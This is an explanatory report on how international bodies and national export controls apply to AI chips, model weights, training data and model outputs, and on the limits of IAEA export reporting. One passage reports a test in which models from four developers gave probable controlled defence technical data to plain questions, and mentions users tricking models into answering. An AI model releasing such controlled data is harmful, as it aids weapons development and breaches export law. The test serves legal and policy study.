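# The IAEA and other international bodies in export controls on sensitive AI-related technology

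## Export controls and the bodies that coordinate them

Export controls are national rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. States use them to keep governments and groups that might misuse weapons from getting the means to make them. Artificial intelligence (AI) came under these rules mainly through its hardware. The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022, largely to limit what Chinese companies can build, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

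Several international bodies work on export controls, but only national governments issue or refuse licences. Export control regimes, which are informal groups of supplier states, agree on common lists of items, and each member then writes the lists into its own law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use and publishes the guidelines that nuclear supplier states have agreed. It has no power to license, block or inspect shipments of AI chips or downloads of AI models.

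Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and security, while sanctions single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) draws this distinction but concedes that the aims of the two have in some cases blurred. The distinction is less clear for the American chip rules, since much in them depends on whether the buyer has its headquarters in China.

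### One licence application

Suppose an American seller wants to ship Nvidia H200 processors, chips for training and running AI models, to a company in China. The seller first has to classify the product by comparing it with the control list, which describes items by technical thresholds rather than brand. The American entry for advanced computing chips, numbered 3A090, relies mainly on "total processing performance", roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The strictest part of the entry begins at 4,800. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the seller needs a licence.

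AI chips are dual-use items, meaning civilian products that can also serve a weapons or military purpose. Because the same chip can rank products for an online shop or help to design a weapon, the law requires a licence for its sale instead of banning it.

The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls. It names the item, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use. According to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers of chips of this class must also certify that supply inside the United States is sufficient, that a third party in the United States has tested the chips, and that the seller has checks on the customer and safeguards on remote access. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Officials also carry out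 an end-use check, which covers what the buyer will do with the chips and whether the buyer is who it claims to be. They may inspect the site before they decide or after delivery.

BIS then weighs the application against a review policy, which can matter as much as the list. Until January 2026, officials started from a presumption of denial for such sales to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that meet the conditions. This changed the seller's prospects without changing the list entry. BIS can approve the sale, usually with conditions, refuse it, or return the application without a decision. It does not send the application to an international body at any stage.

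End-use rules can also cover chips that never enter China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, because it considers them less of a threat.

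A government can require a licence for an unlisted item through a catch-all control, which depends on the end use or the end user. According to SIPRI, the common international version covers unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls depend on someone knowing the intended use, which a buyer with a weapons programme has every reason to conceal. American officials can supply that knowledge themselves through an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company at once and without public comment, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

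### Four things that "sensitive AI-related technology" can mean

Chips and chipmaking equipment are the easiest to control because they are physical goods that are shipped across borders and that engineers can measure against a threshold. When the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026, it added equipment for developing and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks (the patterned plates used to print the finest circuits), single-wafer cleaning equipment and some advanced computing circuits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

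Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are stored as a file, so they can leave a country by download. A company can also sell access to its model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. The United States added the weights of the most advanced models to its control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has summarised the rule's provisions. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed the entry for weights, 4E091.

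Basic learning algorithms are so general and so openly shared that SIPRI expects most of them to fall outside export controls, even when the model built with them is controlled. Training data can reveal more about intended use, because developers select and label it for a purpose that tends to be apparent. Many arms producers build their own data sets, which makes it easier for officials to connect the data with a controlled weapon. A general-purpose data set sold off the shelf does not indicate a military use, though it may be used in the same weapon.

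The remaining meaning is the knowledge that a model can give its user. An engineer who emails a foreign client instructions for building a controlled item may need a licence for the email. A model could produce similar instructions in answer to a question, even though nobody sent a document and no file existed beforehand. Rozenshtein thinks the American definition of "technology", which covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, arguably includes such answers.

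These distinctions arose in practice on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein calls this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described the use of the law as unprecedented. Commerce had not published its legal basis, but its next letter used the ordinary terms of export control. It told Anthropic that it would no longer need a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos,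 But Major Questions Remain*. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the department lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after the original order. This left unsettled whether the order controlled the weights, the dangerous answers or any use of the running model.

### Who belongs to which body

The Zangger Committee, the oldest of the supplier groups, was formed to interpret part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III.2 forbids parties to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude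 Zangger, to work out what the phrase covered. They produced the Trigger List, so called because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards in the receiving country. According to the committee's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), these understandings have no standing in international law, and each member implements them through its own legislation.

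The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test. Its lists go further than the Zangger Committee's, covering dual-use items and technology as well as nuclear equipment. Entries can be very narrow. In 2025, for example, the group amended the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand, to lower the range of outlet temperatures it covers and add helium. The group posts such changes on its website after each annual meeting. The IAEA's role is to publish the accumulated changes every three years, most recently on 21 April 2026. Each government chooses whether to act on the website notice or wait for the IAEA's version. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) set out this procedure at the NPT review conference in May.

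AI chips fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods. It began in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42, according to the head of its secretariat, György Molnár (2026), in a *General Debate Statement* to the Arms Trade Treaty conference in August. It is a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Its decisions require consensus, and Russia has used this rule to block additions to its list.

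The Australia Group does comparable work on chemical and biological weapons. It has grown from 15 members in 1985 to 42 countries and the European Union. According to the Australia Group (2025), its newest member is India, which joined in 2018. In a statement from the June 2026 meeting, the chair stressed that participants keep "sovereign control" over licensing and judge proliferation risks for themselves (Australia Group, 2026).

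The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries founded in 1987, matters less for AI. It describes itself as an informal political understanding. Its 35 partners apply common guidelines to a common list of missile-related equipment, software and technology, so it bears on AI mostly through software for missiles and drones. It also works by consensus. SIPRI (2022) judged that agreement, already fragile, had become even harder to reach after one partner, Russia, invaded another, Ukraine, in February 2022.

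The Security Council's 1540 Committee oversees Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution is binding but does not prescribe a control list.

| Body | Subject | Members | Legal force | Decision rule | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear safeguards, safety and peaceful uses | About 180 states | Treaty body; safeguards agreements bind the states that conclude them | Majority votes, two-thirds on some matters | Yes | Yes |
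| Zangger Committee | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | 39 states | Informal; interprets a binding treaty article | Consensus | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear items, related dual-use items and technology | 48 governments | Political commitment | Consensus | Yes | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and general dual-use goods | 42 states | Political commitment | Consensus | No | Yes |
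| Australia Group | Chemical and biological items | 42 countries and the EU | Political commitment | Consensus | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and related items | 35 states | Political commitment | Consensus | No | Yes |
| 1540 Committee | National controls on weapons of mass destruction | The 15 Security Council members | The resolution binds all states; the committee cannot impose penalties | Consensus | Yes | Yes |

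This membership is awkward for controlling AI chips because Russia belongs to the one regime that covers them and can veto a new entry. China, the main target of the American chip controls, is not a member, so it has no veto and no commitment to follow the regime's lists.

### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes an item is not on a control list. US law has had no separate entry for model weights since November 2026, so exporters need a licence for them only if another entry or a catch-all control applies. A government can fix this by adding an entry to its national list. In a body that decides by consensus, a single member can block a new entry, and states then act on their own. SIPRI's 2025 survey, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, found that a growing number of states and the EU were adopting controls that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not agree on.

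Existing rules may also rely on definitions that do not fit the case. American controls have not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export, which is why, in Rozenshtein's account, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes a similar problem with model outputs, which do not exist until someone requests them. BIS has held that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. Listing more items would not help here, because the problem is how "export" is defined.

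The regimes publish their control lists, so states that are not members can copy them, which narrows the gap in coverage. However, each non-member decides for itself which controls to copy and when to stop applying them. Albania and Montenegro formally declared in 2025 that they would adhere to the Australia Group's rules without joining. China runs its own export controls and has announced that it will add 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export, as Law360 reported in *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

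Finally, a government may fail to enforce a rule it already has. It may choose not to, as when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had a compliance date of 15 May. More often, it probably lacks the means. Customs officers can open a crate of chips, but a transfer of weights or training data is far less visible to them, and proving a violation may require the specialised audits with digital forensics that SIPRI proposes.

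## How control rules apply to AI models, training data and outputs

A government that wants to control an AI model, a training data set or a model's output usually has to classify it as software or technology, two old categories of export control law. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed on definitions of both, which the EU and the United Kingdom use with small changes in their own control lists. Whether an item that meets one of these definitions is controlled usually depends on how closely it is tied to a listed product, and each category has its own test for that.

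### Software and technology

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. It defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Development includes every stage before serial production, from design research to prototypes. Use means operating, installing, maintaining and repairing the product.

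The examples of technical data include "models", a word that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces in the American rules to 1996 at the latest, before advanced AI models existed. The EU added "algorithms" to its examples in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), and the military section of the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) names both algorithms and source code. These additions probably change less than they seem to, because Wassenaar members agree that a list introduced by "such as" only gives examples, so an algorithm could count as technical data before the word was added.

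Model weights do not fit neatly into either category, software or technology. They are numbers rather than instructions and need separate code to run, so a weights file alone is arguably not a program. Combined with that code, it is hard to distinguish from other software. The file may also count as technology if the model has learned information needed to make a listed product. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at SIPRI, accepts both classifications in an analysis of how the shared rules apply to AI. Which category officials choose matters to exporters because the two have different tests and exemptions.

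### "Required" and "specially designed"

Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed product. "Required" technology is the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions for which the product is listed.

Filament-winding machines, for example, wind carbon fibre and similar materials into composite parts, and the Wassenaar list covers them if they coordinate the winding motions in three or more axes. Drawings of the frame and motor housing can help someone build a listed machine, but they would be equally useful for an unlisted two-axis machine, so they are not "required". The method for coordinating the third axis is "required", and it stays under control even if an engineer reuses it in an unlisted machine, because the rules apply to the information regardless of the product it is used for.

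For software, officials ask whether a developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. The Wassenaar list uses "specially designed" throughout but does not define it. Brockmann reports that some states apply the phrase strictly and others leniently. One sign that software meets the test is that it enables a specific function of the listed item or lets the item reach a listed technical parameter.

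A control list can also describe software by what it does. For example, the Wassenaar definition of "intrusion software" covers programs that are specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that extract data or change how the system runs. An AI model that can write such a program on request does not obviously meet that definition, because its developer designed it to write almost anything.

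The link between controlled technology and listed goods is looser for nuclear items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the EU's dual-use list, controls technology "directly associated" with listed nuclear goods.

### From learning algorithm to finished system

Brockmann divides model development into four stages: defining the model's goals, preparing the training data, choosing a learning method and the classifiers that sort inputs into categories, and then training the weights. Brockmann suggests looking for signs at each stage that the work is tied to a controlled item.

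The learning algorithm rarely shows any, because it is too general to be peculiarly responsible for the performance of one product.

Labelled data reveals more, since developers prepare it with a result in mind. An official would learn almost nothing from a set of photographs of carbon fibre. But ten thousand records that match the settings of a three-axis winding machine to measured errors in fibre placement could be technical data even before anyone trains a model on them. American law also treats military data according to its content, whatever the file type. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence items, a training set may be controlled if it reflects the performance specifications of listed weapons or encodes targeting parameters, according to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*.

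Methods that learn from huge sets of unlabelled data are a large exception to this, which Brockmann mentions only in passing. Language models acquire most of their general knowledge this way. For these models, officials can infer much less about anyone's intentions from how the data was prepared, which is otherwise one of their better indicators.

Once a model is trained, the question is whether its weights enable someone to reach the controlled performance. Nobody can tell this by reading the weights, so an official would have to test the model or rely on the developer's records of what went into it.

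Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, shows the model's purpose most clearly. The developer has modified a general product and usually has a written reason for doing so. If a manufacturer then builds the model into a weapon, the separate entries for software and technology on the military lists become relevant. An exporter still has to compare the item with the list; Brockmann does not offer these indicators as a substitute for ordinary classification.

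### Published weights and basic research

Technology is exempt if it is in the public domain, if it is basic scientific research, or if it is the minimum information needed for a patent application. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, if sellers offer it from stock without restriction and buyers can install it without much help, or if it is the minimum code needed to run or maintain an item whose export the government has already authorised. Software has no exemption for basic research, so a university that sends an unpublished model to a partner abroad could claim that exemption only if officials classify the model as technology.

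"In the public domain" means made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. An open-weight model that anyone may download and pass on appears to meet this definition, so the same file may need a licence before a company posts it but not afterwards. The usual justification is that controlling widely available information would be futile. The unenforced American rule of January 2025 on model weights made the same distinction. According to Perkins Coie's summary, it applied only to closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

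If a developer sends weights only to approved applicants, or forbids them to share the file, it has restricted dissemination and the public-domain exemption probably does not apply. Many open-weight licences instead forbid certain uses. The shared definition does not mention use, so these models probably remain in the public domain. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers the act of publishing, because it applies to what "has been made available". On a literal reading, a developer who posts weights containing "required" technology is exporting technology that has not yet been published. Publication may not remove controls on nuclear software, because the EU's note on such software contains no public-domain exemption.

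Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. A study of why neural networks generalise from their training data would qualify, but fine-tuning a model to improve a component for a winding machine would not, even in a university laboratory with no commercial partner.

### Three models and one winding machine

Suppose a foreign engineer wants to design the positioning unit of a three-axis winding machine. The Wassenaar entry covers specially designed components, so the unit is a listed item.

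The engineer might begin with a general chatbot. Its developer trained it on broad data and did not design or modify it for winding machines, so it fails the software test. It probably fails the technology test too, though there is a reasonable counterargument. Different products can share "required" technology, so if a chatbot can reliably explain how to coordinate the third axis, some portion of its weights arguably contains that technology. This argument gets stronger as models become more capable, but it is weaker if the knowledge came from published sources. The lists probably do not cover the chatbot, and its developer would probably need a licence only under a catch-all control, for instance if it learned that a customer works for a missile programme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that American law also prohibits American persons, including companies,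 from supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction, even when none of the items involved is of American origin or otherwise controlled.

Suppose that a manufacturer of winding machines fine-tunes a model on its own confidential test records to design these units, and wants to send the weights to the engineer. It needs a licence because it has modified software for the development of a listed item, and the weights probably also contain the unpublished information needed to get a machine over the threshold. If the model designed the units badly, the technology test might not be met, because that test depends on performance. The software test could still apply, because it depends more on purpose, at least in states that read it that way. Most of the file is an ordinary language model, and only the "required" portion is controlled technology, but nobody can remove that portion from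 the weights before sending them. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a separate small file, in which case that file needs the licence.

The engineer could also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it at home. The original developer needs no licence, because the weights were in the public domain and it did not know about the later use. The fine-tuned version is a new, unpublished item. It is controlled for the same reasons as the manufacturer's model, but only if someone exports it from a country with such controls. If the engineer downloads, trains and uses the model in the same country, nothing controlled has crossed a border. Chinese research institutions affiliated with the People's Liberation Army have already done something similar with military software, using Meta's open Llama model to build a tool for processing intelligence, according to a Reuters investigation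 cited by the American Action Forum.

### When a model's answer is the export

An engineer may not need a copy of a model to get controlled information if a chatbot on an American server will provide it. The two main sets of American rules, ITAR for defence items and the Export Administration Regulations for dual-use ones, define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, by members of the Law Reform Institute, concludes that existing law clearly can cover model outputs.

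The institute also tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert who had previously classified items for the State Department. The testers asked each model for information about several categories of defence articles, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The questions were straightforward, and the testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They did not build anything, so they could not confirm that the answers were correct. They present the result as a proof of concept, which is enough for the legal point because that point does not depend on how often models produce such information.

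Under the dual-use regulations, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. When a model answers a foreign user, that user is the recipient. The institute considers the company that developed and deployed the model the most defensible candidate for exporter, because it chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access. Civil liability is strict, so a user who tricks the model into answering does not automatically relieve the company of responsibility. The article leaves open-weight models aside, but by the same reasoning, a firm that hosts another company's open model would seem to be the exporter of its answers.

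If a model's answer contains controlled technology, the export most plausibly takes place when the answer reaches the user, because BIS does not treat potential access alone as a release. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. This can apply to a laboratory's own foreign employees when they query an unreleased model.

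The hardest case is an answer that combines scattered public facts into usable instructions. It falls between repeating a published passage, which remains exempt, and extrapolating to a method that no one has published, which produces new information that is not exempt. Just Security argues that such a synthesis can be controlled even though each fact was public. A developer could reply that arranging public facts adds nothing that needs a licence. The "required" test suggests asking whether the combination contains something that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance and that a reader could not find in any of the sources. If it does, Just Security's reading seems the better one. Sending the answer to a single user does not count as publishing it. ITAR is stricter because it recognises only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops, libraries and university research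 that is ordinarily published.

Checking whether export rules allow an AI model's output is impractical while a user waits. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and whether its transfer needs a licence also depends on the recipient. A transfer that needs no licence when the recipient is a Canadian in Canada may be illegal when the recipient is a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about their nationality and location.

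The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was blunter, restricting access to whole models. Mayer Brown reports that the department's letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The letter did not name any listed item for which the models were "required". It also treated remote access as a release of technology, although BIS had said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. An answer containing controlled instructions does transfer technology, so BIS could regulate answers without abandoning those opinions, but regulating access itself is much harder to reconcile with them. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded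 the department's authority.

When the institute's article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on outputs. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the Anthropic restrictions were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Standards for reviewing a model would not establish how its developer should classify an answer. Canadian law is more direct about what counts as a transfer, which includes disclosing the content of technology "in any manner" from Canada to a place abroad, according to Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs*. That wording seems to cover a chatbot's answer without any theory of remote access. However, Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*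 describes the effect of Canada's recent control orders on typical generative AI projects as still uncertain.

### Detecting intangible transfers

Wassenaar members agree that their laws should control listed software and technology however they are sent, including by electronic media, fax or telephone. Under an accompanying statement, members are expected to control intangible technology "as far as the scope of their legislation will allow", which gives each government considerable discretion.

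These rules are harder to enforce than to write. A weights file leaves over the same connection as the rest of a company's traffic, and the sender keeps the original, so nothing goes missing. With a chatbot there may be no file, and Just Security notes that an adversary who questions a public model leaves minimal evidence that investigators could discover independently. Many senders do not intend to break any rule, and Brockmann observes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

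The exporter therefore holds most of the evidence. An audit can compare a company's classification of a model with its training records, and digital forensics may recover deleted files or show that someone copied them. Access logs can show which account downloaded the weights, when, and from what network address. If the developer also keeps prompts and answers, an investigator can check whether a particular user received controlled information. The logs cannot show who was using the account, and a network address can be false. They also cover only the developer's own systems. Someone who has downloaded open weights, or stolen closed ones, can run them on a private computer, and the developer will have no record of the prompts.

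Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans to manage sensitive technology inside their laboratories. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt them, with logs of internal model use, screening of personnel, and regular audits. This is realistic for a few thousand employees whose identities the company has checked. It would be much harder for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and logging everything they write would seriously reduce their privacy.

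### Clearer entries and their cost

Developers now have to guess how officials will interpret phrases written for machine tools and aircraft parts. Brockmann wants states to publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the two tests, and to specify which end uses should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons. Brockmann also suggests new list entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters for the associated software and data. Mayer Brown mentions a quicker option for the United States. Once BIS has identified the parameters of concern, it could publish them under its temporary classification for items not yet on the list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

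Such guidance would help the manufacturer with the fine-tuned model and its foreign customers, who could predict the decision. Clearer entries would do little about open weights unless states also narrowed the public-domain exemption, which removes those weights from control however precise the entry is.

That would hinder research, which depends on sharing models and data freely. Brockmann, who favours stronger controls, accepts that they cannot extend to all widely applicable data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Broad limits on outputs would also obstruct legitimate work. The American lists cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields, so a chatbot that refused every question related to a listed item would be of little use to an engineering student. Just Security therefore proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies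 and more flexible ones for ordinary dual-use items.

If American models withhold controlled information that Chinese models provide, American developers lose customers and users still get the information. American law allows BIS to relax a control when a comparable item is available abroad, but officials make that finding one item at a time, and a single foreign chatbot may be able to supply information covered by dozens of control-list entries.

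## What the IAEA learns about nuclear exports and where its powers end

Many governments have to report certain nuclear exports to the IAEA after they take place, but the agency does not decide whether an export may go ahead. Its analysts use the reports to check whether the buyer's country has the nuclear programme it claims to have.

### What the agency may verify, and with whose consent

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, entered into force in July 1957. It authorises the agency to apply safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) to projects it assists and, when states request it, to their other nuclear activities. Inspectors work under a separate agreement with each state, which sets out what they may see, so membership alone does not give them access to a country's facilities.

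Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. About 180 states have one. Each state declares its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and inspectors measure the material and compare it with the records. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements instead. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, three treaty members still had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024, and the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them.

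When nuclear material crosses a border, the agency usually receives reports from both the sender and the receiver, and analysts match the two. Comprehensive agreements do not require similar reports on equipment. This gap became clear in the early 1990s, when IAEA investigators found that Iraq had a secret weapons programme that had relied on imported equipment and materials. According to *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023), the agency's secretariat proposed in 1992 that states be required to report nuclear exports and that the agency verify the reports. The secretariat dropped verification within months. The 35-state Board of Governors was not ready to make reporting compulsory, so it settled for a voluntary scheme in February 1993.

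The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, made reporting binding, but only for states that choose to conclude one. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) summarises an expert panel, which reported that three quarters of the states with a comprehensive agreement also had a protocol in force in 2023. That is about 135 states. The five nuclear-weapon states and India have protocols on their own terms, which brings the total to about 140. A couple of the states without a protocol have substantial nuclear industries. For states without one, the IAEA can conclude that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, but it cannot give the broader assurance that there is no undeclared material.

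### One shipment of rotor tubes

Suppose a company ships 400 centrifuge rotor tubes to a research centre abroad on 10 February, and both countries have a protocol. Rotor tubes are thin-walled cylinders that spin at very high speed to enrich uranium. They appear in Annex II, the protocol's list of reportable equipment and material.

The company needed a licence from its own government, so officials already have the details. An IAEA guide (2016) recommends that states put every Annex II item on their national control lists, which lets them reuse licensing data in their reports. Under Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the exporting state must report what the items are, how many it exported, where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use them, and the date of export. Reports are due within sixty days of the end of each quarter, so the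 deadline in this case is 30 May, and the tubes may already be in use by then.

Analysts in Vienna compare the report with the importing state's declarations. Suppose the state has declared a pilot enrichment plant with 100 centrifuges. Four hundred tubes seem too many for that plant, although some designs join several tubes in one rotor and operators keep spares. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm the delivery, and the state again has sixty days to answer. If the agency asks on 15 June, the answer is due on 14 August, six months after the shipment.

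If the state confirms 400 tubes but the plant has room for only half of them, the agency writes to ask for an explanation. It may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to reply. It can then request "complementary access" to the place where the tubes went, normally with at least 24 hours' written notice. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. The state may shield commercial secrets and sensitive designs from view, as long as the inspectors can still resolve the question. If the state cannot provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way.

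Checking an export is harder if the importing state denies having received anything. The IAEA's right to visit an importer's premises covers locations that the state has identified. The agency can choose another location, but at first it can only take environmental samples there. If the samples don't settle the matter, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors. Tubes that have never held uranium would leave no nuclear traces in a sample.

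What the agency learns also depends on which states have a protocol. If the exporting state has none, it does not have to report the tubes, and analysts may learn of them only from commercial trade data. If only the importing state lacks one, the agency still receives the exporter's report but cannot use the protocol to demand that the importer confirm it. Goodman and Stern consider such reports valuable because the agency often has little other information about these states. They add that analysts have used trade data to work out when a nuclear activity began or ended, and that some of these timelines contradicted what the agency had been told. Sevini and colleagues mention that states sometimes fail to report components of larger plants, or items that go to a laboratory or pilot project.

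Mayhew writes in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the annexes are meant to give the agency a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities, and therefore warns against mistaking them for a control list.

Annex II covers rotor tubes but not the machines used to make them, so a state can export such a machine without telling the IAEA. These are typically flow-forming machines or filament-winding machines like the one in the earlier example, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists both kinds as dual-use items. A state that uses one to make rotor tubes must declare the scale of that work, because it is one of the fifteen activities in Annex I, the protocol's other list. The IAEA may therefore learn about the machine indirectly. No report has to mention an AI model that helps to design the machine.

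### Why Annex II leaves out AI

Annex II has seven groups of entries, all describing physical things. They cover reactors, special materials for reactors, and equipment for reprocessing, fuel fabrication, enrichment, heavy-water production and uranium conversion. The drafters took the list from the voluntary scheme of 1993, which was based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List. Goodman and Stern trace the list to the April 1994 version of the Trigger List, whereas Sevini and colleagues trace it to the October 1995 version.

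By 1995 the Trigger List also covered technology, but Annex II left out technology. An exporter may therefore need a licence to send rotor tube blueprints abroad, even though its government has no duty to report the transfer to the IAEA. The same is true of design software and of model weights trained on the blueprints.

The annex could in principle cover AI chips, since they are equipment, but its entries mostly describe items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. A general-purpose processor does not fit that description, even if a weapons laboratory buys it.

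The agency can also learn about computers from site declarations. A state with a protocol must describe the use and contents of every building on its nuclear sites, so a data centre inside the fence of an enrichment plant should appear in the declaration. The agency can also ask about a building outside the fence if it thinks the building may be "functionally related" to the site, and the IAEA's guide lists buildings that provide computer services as an example. Inspectors could then visit and see the servers. However, the protocol does not expressly allow them to examine the software, and the instruments they usually bring would not show what the servers had been calculating.

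### An amendment clause nobody has used

The Board can amend both annexes on the advice of a working group of experts, which any IAEA member state may join. An amendment takes effect in all protocols four months later. The drafters made the procedure simple because they expected the lists to need regular updates, but no such working group has met in more than a quarter of a century.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has meanwhile kept revising its Trigger List. Sevini and colleagues count ten substantial additions since 1997 that Annex II lacks, among them special valves for enrichment plants. They regard realigning the two lists as the easiest improvement. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew 2022), from a project at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, considers 38 technologies that the annexes omit or describe poorly. It develops twelve of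 them into case studies, none of which is about software. One is the electrorefiner, which some newer reprocessing methods use and which the existing entries do not address. Other problems are more mundane, such as a coolant-pump entry that cites an American engineering standard that has since been revised. Mayhew also thinks that experts might delete some entries, such as the one for nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain.

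The only serious attempt to start a review failed. In 2006 the secretariat suggested that Committee 25, a committee of the Board, recommend setting up the working group. The committee met six times between 2005 and 2007 and could not agree on any recommendation. According to Mayhew, it failed because politics drove it from the outset. Some governments may also fear having to change their domestic laws, and Sevini and colleagues observe that the secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to move first. States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have another reason for caution, because they had no say in the list they would be asked to copy.

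Goodman and Stern suggest updating the voluntary scheme first, because it has its own list and amendment procedure. Reporting began the same way in the 1990s, when willing states went ahead of reluctant ones. However, although 35 states and the European Union had committed to the scheme by 2022, few states had submitted reports.

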